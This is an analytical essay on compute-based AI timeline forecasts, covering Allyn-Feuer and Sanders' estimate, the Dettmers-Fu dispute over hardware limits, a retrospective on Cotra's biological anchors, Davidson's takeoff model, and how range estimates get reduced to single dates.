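Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, and think it 80% likely that AGI will need an amount within four orders of magnitude (OOM) of that. They estimate that hardware is about five OOM less cost-efficient than the brain and will improve by no more than about two OOM within 15 years. Hardware would still be three OOM short, so AGI would have to run on a thousandth of the computation they attribute to the brain. A normal distribution with 80% of its probability within four OOM of the centre has a standard deviation of 3.1 OOM. It gives a 17% chance of a value at least three OOM below the centre, close to their estimate of 16%.

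Their figure for the brain is five to six OOM above Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. Centring the same distribution on his estimate raises the probability of the cost step to 79% and the total to 2.0%. The assumption about hardware matters much less. It is two OOM of improvement in 15 years, or 1.36x a year, which is the bottom of Epoch AI's interval for growth in performance per dollar. At Epoch AI's central rate of 1.49x, hardware improves by 2.6 OOM over the same period, and the probability of the cost step rises only to 22%.

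Chip prices lead to a similar conclusion. By Epoch AI's figures for price and depreciation, an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour, before electricity and the operator's profit. At 40% utilisation, 10^15 FLOP/s takes two or three of these chips and costs about $3.50 an hour, well under the $25 limit. A requirement of 10^17 FLOP/s costs $350 an hour, so hardware would have to become 14 times as cheap, which is within the improvement that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect. The middle of their range would cost about $1.1 million an hour. The step therefore depends mostly on an estimate of the brain's compute that is high compared with Carlsmith's.

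### Steps that succeed together

Multiplying the ten numbers is correct only if each is conditional on all the earlier steps succeeding. If they were unconditional probabilities, the chance that all ten steps succeed could be anywhere from zero to 16%, the probability of the least likely step.

Suppose ten steps each have a 58% chance of success overall. In half of all possible futures, AI development is easy and each step has a 90% chance, and in the other half it is hard and each has a 26% chance. All ten then succeed about 17% of the time, more than 40 times as often as multiplying ten 58% chances together would suggest. Each success is evidence that development is easy, so the correct conditional probabilities rise from 58% for the first step to 76% for the second and 85% for the third.

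Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipate this objection. They assume that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than the world does today, and say that their unconditional probability for that step would be substantially lower. They also lower some probabilities because they think war and heavy regulation would become more likely as AGI approached. So the objection has to be that they adjusted too little.

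There is some reason to think so for the production step. They expect production to be easy if AGI needs about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needs a billion. Running costs depend on the same computing requirement, so if AGI is cheap enough to pass the cost step, it probably needs fewer wafers too. Disasters may also cluster. For example, a war over Taiwan could both stop chip production and cause a depression. The five steps about avoiding derailment have a joint probability of 38%, but this would rise to as much as 70% if the less likely disasters happened only alongside a more likely one. That change alone would raise the total from 0.40% to 0.74%.

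Being very uncertain about each probability gives a critic no reason to expect a higher total unless the probabilities vary together, because the average of a product of independent numbers equals the product of their averages.

The result is also low because the target is strict. An AGI that is expensive, or that does all office work but no physical work, would not count. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect remarkable progress by 2043 and think transformative AGI is substantially more likely after that. Their result doesn't support the claim that human-level AI needs more compute than anyone will have.

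### Dettmers and Fu on the limits of chips

*Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) is more pessimistic about hardware. Dettmers, who works at the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods of running models on low-precision numbers. He argues that the performance of graphics chips per unit of cost peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features that designers can add only once: 16-bit, 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers, special circuits for multiplying matrices, and faster memory. He thinks these are now nearly exhausted. Better ways of connecting chips within a rack still help, but he expects those improvements to run out in 2026 or 2027.

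His physical argument is about moving data. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but a chip also has to bring data to the circuits that use it, and this becomes much less efficient as the distance grows. Larger memories are slower because they are farther away. He says that a manufacturer could easily build a chip that performs 10^19 FLOP/s, but that no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

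He combines this with the claim that steady improvement in AI takes exponentially growing resources. In the past, better chips offset that growth, so costs rose only slowly. Without better chips, developers have to pay for all of the growth, and he expects scaling to become physically infeasible in one or two years.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied with an essay titled *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and inference often less than 10%. He adds that developers could train with 4-bit numbers, and that today's models don't yet reflect what current hardware can do, because developers trained them on older hardware and have yet to make full use of clusters with more than 100,000 of the newest chips.

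Fu's software gains are also limited. Raising utilisation from 20% to 40% doubles the useful computation, and moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers can double it again. Training compute has recently grown 5x a year, so a fourfold gain equals about ten months of growth. Even perfect utilisation combined with 4-bit numbers would give only a tenfold gain, or about 17 months of growth. Epoch AI estimates typical utilisation at 40%, and if that is closer to the truth than 20%, the possible gains are smaller.

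Dettmers's point about newer clusters has better support. In an interview quoted in the discussion of *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, the industry analyst Dylan Patel expects Anthropic to have more than 2 gigawatts of its own by the end of 2026, and 5 or 6 including the cloud services that sell access to its models. At 10^12 FLOP per joule and 40% utilisation, two gigawatts supply 7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. That is about 14 times Grok 4's total, compared with ten times for the largest data centre known so far. Hardware already built or planned can provide this growth, but it falls mostly within the one or two years that Dettmers allows. Evidence about clusters from 2028 onwards will test his deadline better.

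Data on chip prices are harder to reconcile with Dettmers's account. Epoch AI's trend of 1.49x a year in performance per dollar would produce a 16-fold gain over seven years. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers could explain a factor of four, leaving another factor of four. Other one-off features may account for the rest, but a long series of them can look much like steady progress to a buyer. Dettmers needs a reason to think the series has ended, and Epoch AI's finding of a roughly yearly doubling since mid-2024 doesn't yet show that. The useful comparison over the next few years is how fast new chips run real models, per dollar and in the same number format, because peak speeds can hide the memory problem he describes.

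A complete halt in chip improvement would not stop scaling by itself. Spending on the largest training runs has grown 3.5x a year, and if that growth continued, a gap of 6 orders of magnitude would take 11 years to close instead of 8.6. Dettmers's deadline therefore also depends on money and power running out, which Epoch AI does not expect before 2030.

He also never estimates how much compute AGI requires, so his argument has no margin to calculate. Suppose he is right and training compute grows 5x a year from Grok 4's release in mid-2025 until the end of 2027, then stops. The largest run would reach about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. That is far more than the 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime, based on Carlsmith's central figure, and far less than Cotra's 10^41 FLOP for evolution. His definition of AGI includes physical work, and he argues separately that data for training robots is too expensive to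 collect, but this argument doesn't concern a limit on chips.

In comments he wrote as a PhD student, Dettmers based his case on the brain instead. He argued that it computes many orders of magnitude more densely than any classical computer ever will, on about 20 watts, and that a silicon copy would overheat. This may well be true, but an AI system can fill a warehouse and draw megawatts. Whether the comparison implies a limit on AI depends on how much computation the brain does. If it does 10^15 FLOP/s, a few chips drawing about a kilowatt are enough to match it.

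Dettmers and Fu disagree less about what AI can already do. When they discussed their essays on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), both recommended using AI agents, and Fu said that agents can already help write the low-level programs that determine how well chips are used. If so, some of the unused capacity he describes may become easier to recover, although the maximum gain is still a few-fold.

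## Checking the biological anchors forecast against later data

Cotra's 2020 forecast compared the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, with the compute a developer could afford. It projected that the two would meet around 2050. We can now check the supply side of the model against six years of data on spending, chips and methods, but these data provide much less evidence about how much compute transformative AI needs.

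### Six anchors and a reserve

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. She had no direct evidence, so she set out six hypotheses based on biology and gave each a probability.

Three of them, the neural network anchors, share a formula:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

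Cotra assumed that the model would run on about 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her central figure for the brain, and have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. Under her rule, the number of data points grows with the number of parameters. If the rule is simplified to one data point per parameter, training requires 3 × 10^30 FLOP when each data point covers a second of experience and 10^38 FLOP when it covers a year. Her own medians range from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

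She calls the length of a data point the horizon length, and says it is her biggest source of uncertainty. Predicting the next word has a short horizon because each prediction can be checked almost at once. Learning how to master new skills may have a horizon of months or years, because the developer can't tell how well an attempt went until it ends.

The genome anchor also assumes a long horizon, but its model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 7.5 × 10^8. The lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a human brain performs while growing to adulthood. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because models need much more data than people do. By her estimate, GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. She left the evolution anchor at 10^41 FLOP.

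| Anchor | Probability | Median requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^27 |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds or minutes | 20% | 10^31 |
| Genome | 10% | about 10^33 |
| Neural network, horizon of hours or days | 30% | about 10^35 |
| Neural network, horizon of a year or more | 15% | 10^38 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 |
| More than any anchor predicts | 10% | |

The genome and medium-horizon figures are rough calculations with one data point per parameter.

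The last row covers the possibility that all six anchors are too low. Cotra thought 25% would also be defensible there, but could not see a case for 50%. In her calculation of dates, this row means no transformative AI this century.

She also cut off the low end of the distribution. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, with about 10^23 FLOP, and companies could afford far more. She reasoned that if 10^23 FLOP were enough for a transformative model, somebody would probably have trained one. She therefore set the probability below 10^23 FLOP to zero and reduced it between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, with smaller reductions at higher values. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

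*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. The three anchors with the lowest compute estimates hold 35% of the probability, and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65%, so the median requirement is roughly 10^35 FLOP, about 12 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute.

### From a requirement to a date

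Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* lists the three trends that turn this requirement into a date: better algorithms, cheaper computation and greater willingness to spend. For each year, the price of computation and willingness to spend determine the largest affordable training run, while algorithmic progress shifts the whole requirement distribution downwards. The probability that there is enough compute is the share of the distribution below the largest affordable run. *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander's essay on the report, gives this probability as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

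Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025. Spending would then grow more slowly until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a share she based on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. For the United States in 2023, that would have been about $230 billion.

To test how sensitive the result was, she published two sets of inputs besides her best guess: a conservative set, which gave a median of 2090, and an aggressive set, which gave 2040. Readers could also enter their own values in a spreadsheet. But changing several inputs together doesn't show which one moved the date, and the ranges reflected how much she knew about each input. She had spent most of her time on the compute requirement. Of the model's four main components, she wrote, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress."

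### Growth in effective compute

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) compared the growth rates that Cotra and Davidson assumed with Epoch AI's later estimates. He drew on John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model.

| Yearly growth | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

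The forecast for physical compute is the forecast total divided by 1.3. By coincidence, 3.6x is both the forecast figure for effective compute and the actual figure for the physical compute that developers used.

Crox reports a larger gap, with forecast growth of 2.5x a year and observed growth of 12x. Both later estimates assume that algorithms improve 3x a year, so they differ only in their figures for growth in physical compute. Alexander's table multiplies the growth in spending, computation per dollar and the length of training runs. Crox uses the trend in training compute, which is 4x to 5x a year, and multiplying the lower figure by 3 gives 12x.

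| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cross 12 OOM |
|---|---|
| 2.5x, Davidson's original model according to Crox | 30 |
| 3.6x, forecast according to Alexander | 22 |
| 10.7x, later estimate in Alexander | 12 |
| 12x, later estimate in Crox | 11 |

The two forecast rates probably differ because they describe different periods. Steady growth of 3.6x a year from 2020 would reach 12 orders of magnitude by about 2042, ten years before Cotra's median of 2052. If growth was 3.6x a year only until 2025, it would have to fall to 2.2x a year afterwards to reach 12 orders of magnitude in 2052. Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 do imply growth of about 2.1x to 2.5x a year. Her date therefore depended on a slowdown that was only just due to begin when Alexander and Crox made their comparisons.

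Most of the forecast's error came from its estimate of algorithmic progress. Correcting only that estimate shortens the forecast from 22 years to 13, while correcting only physical compute shortens it to 18. This supports Alexander's view that one corrected input would have brought the forecast very close to present expectations.

### Why the algorithmic estimate was so low

Cotra relied mainly on one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. It measured how much compute later image-recognition programs needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012. By 2019, the best one needed 44 times less compute. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, or improved by 1.7x a year. An older review of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months, or 1.3x to 1.9x a year.

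She then chose a slower rate, because researchers can improve quickly on a narrow test with a clear score, but nobody could optimise directly for a transformative task that no model had yet performed. Such a task might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She said the choice left a lot of room for judgement and expected many readers to choose differently. If she had kept the 1.7x rate, the wait would have been 18 years instead of 22, so the adjustment explains less than half of the error.

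The rest came from using AlexNet's performance as the measure. Alexander cites later research in which the apparent speed of progress varies tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and developers of the largest models were working on much harder ones.

However, the figure of 3x a year is very uncertain. If Whitfill's rough correction to 1.13x is right, effective compute has grown only 4.1x a year, close to the original forecast, and 12 orders of magnitude would take 20 years. At the 6x that Ho and colleagues found, they would take nine years. The later data show clearly that Cotra underestimated physical compute. She probably underestimated algorithmic progress by more, but this is less certain.

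### The two changes in the update of Davidson's model

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) studied how quickly AI would go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. He weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. A task counts as automatable only if businesses could profitably hand it to AI within a year of making that a priority.

Davidson's model adds two feedback loops to Cotra's framework. As AI becomes useful, companies invest more in it, and AI systems start to do some of the research that improves chips and algorithms. Growth in effective compute can therefore accelerate before AI can do everything. His central estimate was that going from 1% to 20% of tasks takes 2 orders of magnitude more effective compute, and reaching 100% takes another 4. Full automation required 10^36 FLOP, and Crox gives the original date as about 2040.

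Crox changed both the growth rates and the requirement:

| Version | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original model | about 2040 |
| New growth rates only | late 2034 |
| New requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

His overall estimate, which averages over faster and slower scenarios, is 2030.

To obtain the new requirement, Crox assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks and that they represented about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. On Davidson's scale, the step from 2.5% to 100% is about 5.4 orders of magnitude, which puts full automation at roughly 2 × 10^32 FLOP. This is 3.7 orders of magnitude below the original requirement. At growth of 2.5x a year, the lower requirement brings full automation forward by nine years, but at 12x by only about three and a half.

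Epoch AI's numbers alone move the date in Davidson's model only to late 2034. Alexander writes that the model gives 2030 once Crox enters those numbers, but the rest of the change comes from the new requirement, which is much less well supported. Crox points to tests in which AI systems matched researchers given a few hours, but says the share of research AI can automate is hard to establish from data.

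The exact share matters little. Moving it from 1% to 10% changes the requirement by 1.5 orders of magnitude, or less than a year and a half at 12x growth per year. The assumption that six orders of magnitude separate 1% from 100% matters more. Davidson based it on considerations such as how animals' abilities change with brain size, and no data since 2023 provide a test of it.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

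Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole method. He argued that machines use computation so differently from brains that the amount a brain uses is almost no guide to how much a machine needs. He also expected the first human-level AI to come from a method unknown in 2020, in which case Cotra's estimates of parameters and data might describe a system nobody would build. He noted that her median fitted "Platt's law", a half-joking rule that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away.

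Cotra wrote the report for Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, then one of its heads, replied that the report doesn't assume today's methods will produce transformative AI. He argued that once one route becomes affordable, developers might take it or find a cheaper one, so the estimate serves as a rough bound. He thought Platt's law fitted past forecasts poorly. His own median forecast was forty years away, and some people who used the same report had medians of fifteen years or less. He didn't count the report's resemblance to earlier forecasts against it, because "a few decades" may have been a good answer all along.

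Later events have supported Yudkowsky's expectation of an early date more than his reasons for it. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving a little beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Developers have since kept getting better results from larger training runs, although they have also changed their training methods. Alexander finds no change of method since 2020 large enough to count as the shift Yudkowsky predicted. But he gives Yudkowsky credit for arguing more generally that either deep learning would succeed early or researchers would find something better before the 2050s. Either outcome favoured a date earlier than Cotra's.

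### Hidden dependence on two trends

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in chips, would continue. If hardware keeps getting cheaper, even a simulation of evolution eventually becomes affordable. Alexander answered that every forecast has background assumptions, and that the model is still useful because it calculates a date from them.

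The spending cap shows why nostalgebraist had a point. AlphaStar cost about $1 million, so raising spending to $230 billion gives 5.4 orders of magnitude more compute. Getting from AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP to the median requirement of 10^35 takes 12 orders of magnitude. The other 6.6 have to come from lower prices and better algorithms, however quickly spending reaches its limit. If prices halve every 2.5 years and algorithms improve 1.3x a year, the combined gain is 0.23 orders of magnitude a year. Closing the gap then takes about 28 years, which leads almost exactly to Cotra's median date. If algorithms improve 3x a year instead, it takes about 11 years.

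Two growth rates therefore largely determined when the median requirement became affordable. Nostalgebraist stressed the hardware trend, which Cotra had estimated fairly well, and mentioned algorithmic progress only briefly. He complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things, and the later data support that complaint.

### Rates entered as single values

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, concluded that the model was overconfident because Cotra gave the compute requirement a distribution but entered the halving times for prices and algorithms as fixed numbers. He also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she expected, though he had two more years of data than she did.

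Suppose, for illustration, that the gap has a normal distribution around 12 orders of magnitude with a standard deviation of 4, and that effective compute grows exactly 3.6x a year. The chance of closing the gap within 12 years is then 9%. Giving growth a standard deviation of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year raises the chance only to 13%, while centring growth on 10.7x rather than 3.6x raises it to just over half. Distributions would have represented the forecast's uncertainty better, but most of the error came from the wrong central value.

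They would still have shown which inputs to examine. In the same example, growth accounts for 26% of the variance in the margin after 12 years and 69% after 30. Alexander suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified algorithmic progress as crucial and given more weight to an early date. Whether it would have done so depends on the range used for algorithmic progress. The studies available to Cotra supported 1.3x to 1.9x a year, and an analyst who used those figures as limits would have excluded 3x.

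A break-even value would have avoided this problem because it needs no range. With physical compute growing 2.8x a year, algorithms would have to improve 2.3x a year to close the gap by 2035. A reader could have seen that algorithmic progress only slightly faster than the fastest rate in her evidence would bring the date forward by many years.

### Responses to the retrospective

In the discussion of Alexander's post, a commenter suggested that social pressure had largely determined the answer in advance. The commenter thought that if Cotra had used the right rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted other inputs until the date looked reasonable again. The commenter attributed this to the motivated thinking that most people are prone to, not to deceit.

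Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom to choose, since there was hardly any research on algorithmic progress and her other inputs were roughly right. The commenter pointed to Cotra's 2022 revision, which listed about five reasons for an earlier date, none of them simply faster algorithmic progress. By then her median had moved to 2040, as Hadshar also records. The revision shows that reasonable changes to other inputs could move the date a long way, but it can't show that she would have made them to protect a conclusion. Testing that would require knowing what she chose before she saw the results.

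A critic on the forum LessWrong questioned the way the model combines guesses. When an estimate multiplies five rough numbers, each wrong by a factor of 2 in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically wrong by a factor of less than 5. The critic argued that this doesn't hold if even one number has no connection with reality, and took the evolution anchor's reliance on tiny worms as a sign that some of Cotra's numbers had none. Growth rates are also an exception, because their errors compound. Cotra's rate for algorithms was too low by a factor of only 2.3, but over ten years that produces an error of 3.6 orders of magnitude.

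The same critic disputed Alexander's claim that progress has stayed within the old framework. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the last. Much of the recent improvement came from letting models reason for longer before they answer, which uses inference compute. Another participant replied that longer reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, which limits its effect. Alexander acknowledges that models began to use more inference compute in 2024, but considers the change too small to explain the error. The change still complicates the check, because Cotra's model has a single requirement for training compute, and no single requirement exists if developers can substitute inference compute for training compute.

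### What remains untested in the requirement

The next table starts from GPT-3 and shows how long it would take to reach each anchor's median.

| Anchor | Growth of 3.6x | Growth of 10.7x |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 6 years | 3 years |
| Short horizon | 14 years | 7 years |
| Genome | 17 years | 9 years |
| Medium horizon | 21 years | 11 years |
| Long horizon | 26 years | 14 years |
| Evolution | 31 years | 17 years |

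Faster growth brings the dates closer together, but the first and last are still 14 years apart. Alexander plays down the choice of anchor because the high and low ones roughly cancel out and progress in algorithms compounds. This explains why the median barely moves when he keeps only the middle anchor. The choice still matters, though, because the correct requirement could be near either end.

Later data has meaningfully tested only the low end of the forecast. Grok 4 came out five years after Cotra's report. If algorithms improved 3x a year, its training compute is equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, a hundred times the lifetime anchor's median. Grok 4 did not transform the economy, which is evidence against the lower part of that anchor. But Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the total weight, so the overall distribution hardly changes. If 2020-equivalent training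 compute grows 10.7x a year, it could reach the short-horizon anchor's median around the end of 2027, which would be a more informative test.

METR measures the length of task that a finished model can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience in each training example. Alexander thinks that METR's measurements already rule out the short-horizon anchor, because AI systems can do tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being generally intelligent. But a model trained largely to predict the next word may learn to complete tasks that take hours, and Cotra gave the short-horizon anchor 20% partly because skills learned that way might transfer to longer tasks.

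The requirement's starting year is also a problem. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on an observation by David Schneider-Joseph, who had commented on Davidson's report. To judge how far AI methods lagged behind the brain, Cotra compared human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons have little to do with the algorithms of 2020, and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Yet the model treats the result as the requirement in 2020 and reduces it every year after that. Correcting the growth rate makes this problem more serious, because moving the starting year by twenty years changes the requirement by 2.3 orders of magnitude if algorithms improve 1.3x a year, and by 9.5 if they improve 3x.

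Epoch AI's Direct Approach estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws, the measured relations between compute and performance, instead of from biology. According to *xpt forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, the model's default settings give a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median date of 2036. The model also uses newer data on growth, so its earlier date does not independently confirm Cotra's requirement. The defaults extrapolate past trends and do not represent the overall view of Epoch AI's staff.

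Growth may also slow. At 10.7x a year, growth would have covered about 6.2 of the 12 orders of magnitude by 2026. If it then dropped to the 2.2x a year that Cotra's median implies for the years after 2025, the remaining 5.8 would take 17 years and the crossing would come in 2043. Growth so far would still have brought her date forward by nine years. The gain would be smaller if algorithms have improved more slowly since 2020 than this assumes.

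Alexander says that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible" and that most current views fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He says those who still expect later dates mostly think present methods will fail. But a high compute requirement could put the date in the 2050s even if the methods work. If compute grows 10.7x a year until 2026 and 2.2x a year afterwards, it would reach the long-horizon anchor's median in about 2050 and the evolution anchor's in about 2059.

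## Reporting a rough bound without turning it into a prediction

Compute forecasts often reach the public as a single year, even when the forecaster published a wide range. One writer replaces the range with its midpoint, another enters the midpoint into a new model, and a third quotes the model's output as a date. The date then looks far more precise than the evidence behind it, even if all the arithmetic is correct.

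### What happened to Cotra's range

Epoch AI's *GATE* uses a "rough central estimate" of 10^36.5 FLOP, taken from Cotra's distribution, for the compute needed to train AI that can do every task in the economy. Users can choose any value from 10^33 to 10^41. GATE's documentation includes this range, but people who quote the estimate may leave it out. Writing the estimate as 3.16 × 10^36 makes it look accurate to within 1%, although the ends of the range differ by a factor of 100 million.

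The next table shows how much the date changes across the range. It starts from 5 × 10^25 FLOP, GATE's figure for the largest training run at the beginning of 2025, and uses the two growth rates from Alexander's comparison. In GATE, growth depends on investment, so these dates are not GATE's forecasts.

| Requirement (FLOP) | Growth of 3.6x a year | Growth of 10.7x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 2038 | 2032 |
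| 10^36.5 | 2044 | 2035 |
| 10^41 | 2052 | 2039 |

Someone who repeats only the central requirement and the faster growth rate gets 2035. The full table runs from 2032 to 2052.

The central figure also affects another GATE input, which sets how early AI starts to automate more of the economy. Epoch AI assumed this would happen after ten years of growth, at 10^30.5 FLOP. That leaves 6 of the roughly 11 orders of magnitude between the largest run in 2025 and full automation, a fraction of 0.55. The fraction would be 0.34 with a requirement of 10^33 FLOP and 0.69 with 10^41 FLOP. Epoch AI also divided by 11 to get its range for this fraction, 0.4 to 0.8. A user who changes the requirement but not the fraction is therefore still relying on the old central figure.

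GATE also seems to have dropped the year attached to the requirement. Cotra estimated the compute needed with 2020 methods, but GATE measures effective compute relative to early-2025 methods, and its explanation of the figure mentions no adjustment. If algorithms improved 3x a year in between, a requirement of 10^36.5 FLOP in 2020 would have fallen to about 10^34.1.

An estimate can also seem better supported than it is when other models reuse its method. AI Futures Project notes that Davidson's model and GATE both determined the training requirement by Cotra's method, so similar figures in all three are not independent confirmation. Even Cotra's full range, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put at about 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP, depends on a single estimate of how much computation the brain does.

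A model's outputs are also easy to quote without their qualifications. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* advises against reading the model's results as precise quantitative predictions. With the default inputs, 20% of world output goes immediately to AI development. This is nearly $20 trillion a year, about 100 times GATE's own estimate of actual spending on compute in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* nevertheless quotes GATE's growth rate of 12% for the world economy once AI has automated 40% of tasks. The article uses this number to argue that growth would be far from normal, which is a reasonable qualitative use.

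### A date that lost its scenarios

Crox's update of Davidson's model changed in a similar way. In his post *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), he dates full automation to 2026 in an aggressive scenario, 2027 or 2028 in the central one, and 2035 in a conservative one. The mean is 2030.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites Crox for the claim that updated trend data give central estimates around 2030 instead of 2040. This summary omits the nine years between his fastest and slowest scenarios. It also attributes the whole change to the new data, although the new growth rates alone moved the date only to late 2034.

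### Mean, median and most likely value

Forecasters often give an uncertain quantity a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a normal distribution. The true value is equally likely to be above or below the median. The mean is higher than the median because a few enormous values pull it up. If s is the standard deviation in orders of magnitude,

mean / median = 10^(1.15 × s²)

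| Standard deviation | Mean divided by median | Chance that the true value exceeds the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 OOM | 1.9 | 28% |
| 0.7 OOM | 3.7 | 21% |
| 1 OOM | 14 | 12% |
| 2 OOM | 40,000 | 1% |

With a standard deviation of 1 OOM, the distribution peaks at about 1/200 of the median, and its most likely value is smaller than its average by a factor of almost 3,000. A "central estimate" could refer to either value if the report doesn't specify which.

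GATE, for example, uses an estimate that present chip technology could eventually reach 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule with 4-bit numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.7 OOM. This figure is a geometric mean (an average taken over logarithms), which equals the median for a lognormal distribution. The ordinary mean would be 1.8 × 10^16. Reporting that as the expected limit would make the technology look almost four times as promising without any new evidence.

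The mean also gives inconsistent results when an analyst inverts a quantity. Suppose FLOP per dollar has a standard deviation of 1 OOM. Its mean is then 14 times its median, but the mean of dollars per FLOP is also 14 times its median. If one forecaster divides a training requirement by the mean FLOP per dollar and another multiplies it by the mean dollars per FLOP, their cost estimates will differ 200-fold, whereas with medians they would get the same answer.

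Different ways of averaging the two ends of a range can give very different results. The ordinary average of 10^33 and 10^41 is 5 × 10^40, which is near the top of the range on a logarithmic scale, while averaging the exponents gives 10^37. The ordinary average is appropriate for some purposes, such as budgeting for the total cost of many projects, but a median with a range is more informative for judging whether a requirement exceeds supply.

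### Karnofsky's case for bounds

Karnofsky accepts most of the criticisms he has heard of Cotra's method and still defends it. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he argues that the method can't identify the most likely year for transformative AI because it leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter. He contrasts it with climate models, whose builders try to include every major influence on temperature. Cotra's calculation is based on the assumptions that developers will create transformative AI through one huge trial-and-error training run and that compute is the only major obstacle. Karnofsky thinks both assumptions are probably wrong. Suitable training data may be very hard to obtain, which would delay transformative AI, or a breakthrough in algorithms could bring it much sooner.

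He uses the method to judge which probabilities are hard to defend:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

On Cotra's figures, developers could afford arguably the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing by 2060, and they would have had 40 years to deal with other obstacles. By 2100, they could afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed. Karnofsky sees plausible scenarios in which developers have enough compute by 2036, but not if training needs long-horizon tasks. He also thinks 15 years may be too short to assemble the right data.

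Cotra's calculation directly supports a conditional bound: if training by one of her routes works, lack of compute stops being an obstacle by a certain date. This is a good answer to the claim that a lack of compute alone will prevent transformative AI this century. The bound does not give an earliest date, because a better method might need far less compute.

Karnofsky's lower limits depend on his own judgement as well as on Cotra's model, which gives a probability of almost 80% that there will be enough compute for transformative AI by 2100. If transformative AI needs that much compute, his 67% implies an 83% chance that developers will also have solved every other problem by then, and even his lower limit of 33% implies 42%. Both implied figures would be lower if transformative AI could be built with less compute. They come from his judgement that 80 years is a long time and that the incentives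 to solve the remaining problems will be strong.

Karnofsky's upper limit for 2036 is now harder to defend, because it relied partly on long-horizon training being unaffordable by then. At the faster of Alexander's two growth rates, effective compute reaches the long-horizon anchor's median of 10^38 FLOP in 2034 instead of 2046. Reaching it by 2036 requires growth of about 8x a year. Karnofsky expected that better estimates of these trends would not radically change the picture. That still seems right for 2060 and 2100, but for 2036 the faster rate removes affordability as a reason for his limit, leaving the difficulty of getting data and setting up training.

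### Checking conclusions against a stated uncertainty

Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, a preprint from May, gives the combined uncertainty of his result and names two conclusions that he considers robust. This is good practice because readers can check the conclusions against the range. He estimates how much machine thinking an energy supply could support, in units of a human brain:

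brain-equivalents = power × share used for AI × FLOP per joule / FLOP/s per brain

His central values are 10^12 FLOP per joule and 10^16 FLOP/s per brain. When the brain's computation and AI's share of computing vary together, he puts the uncertainty at 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude either way. The scale is named after the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by energy use. A Type I civilisation uses about 10^16 watts, 500 times what humanity uses now.

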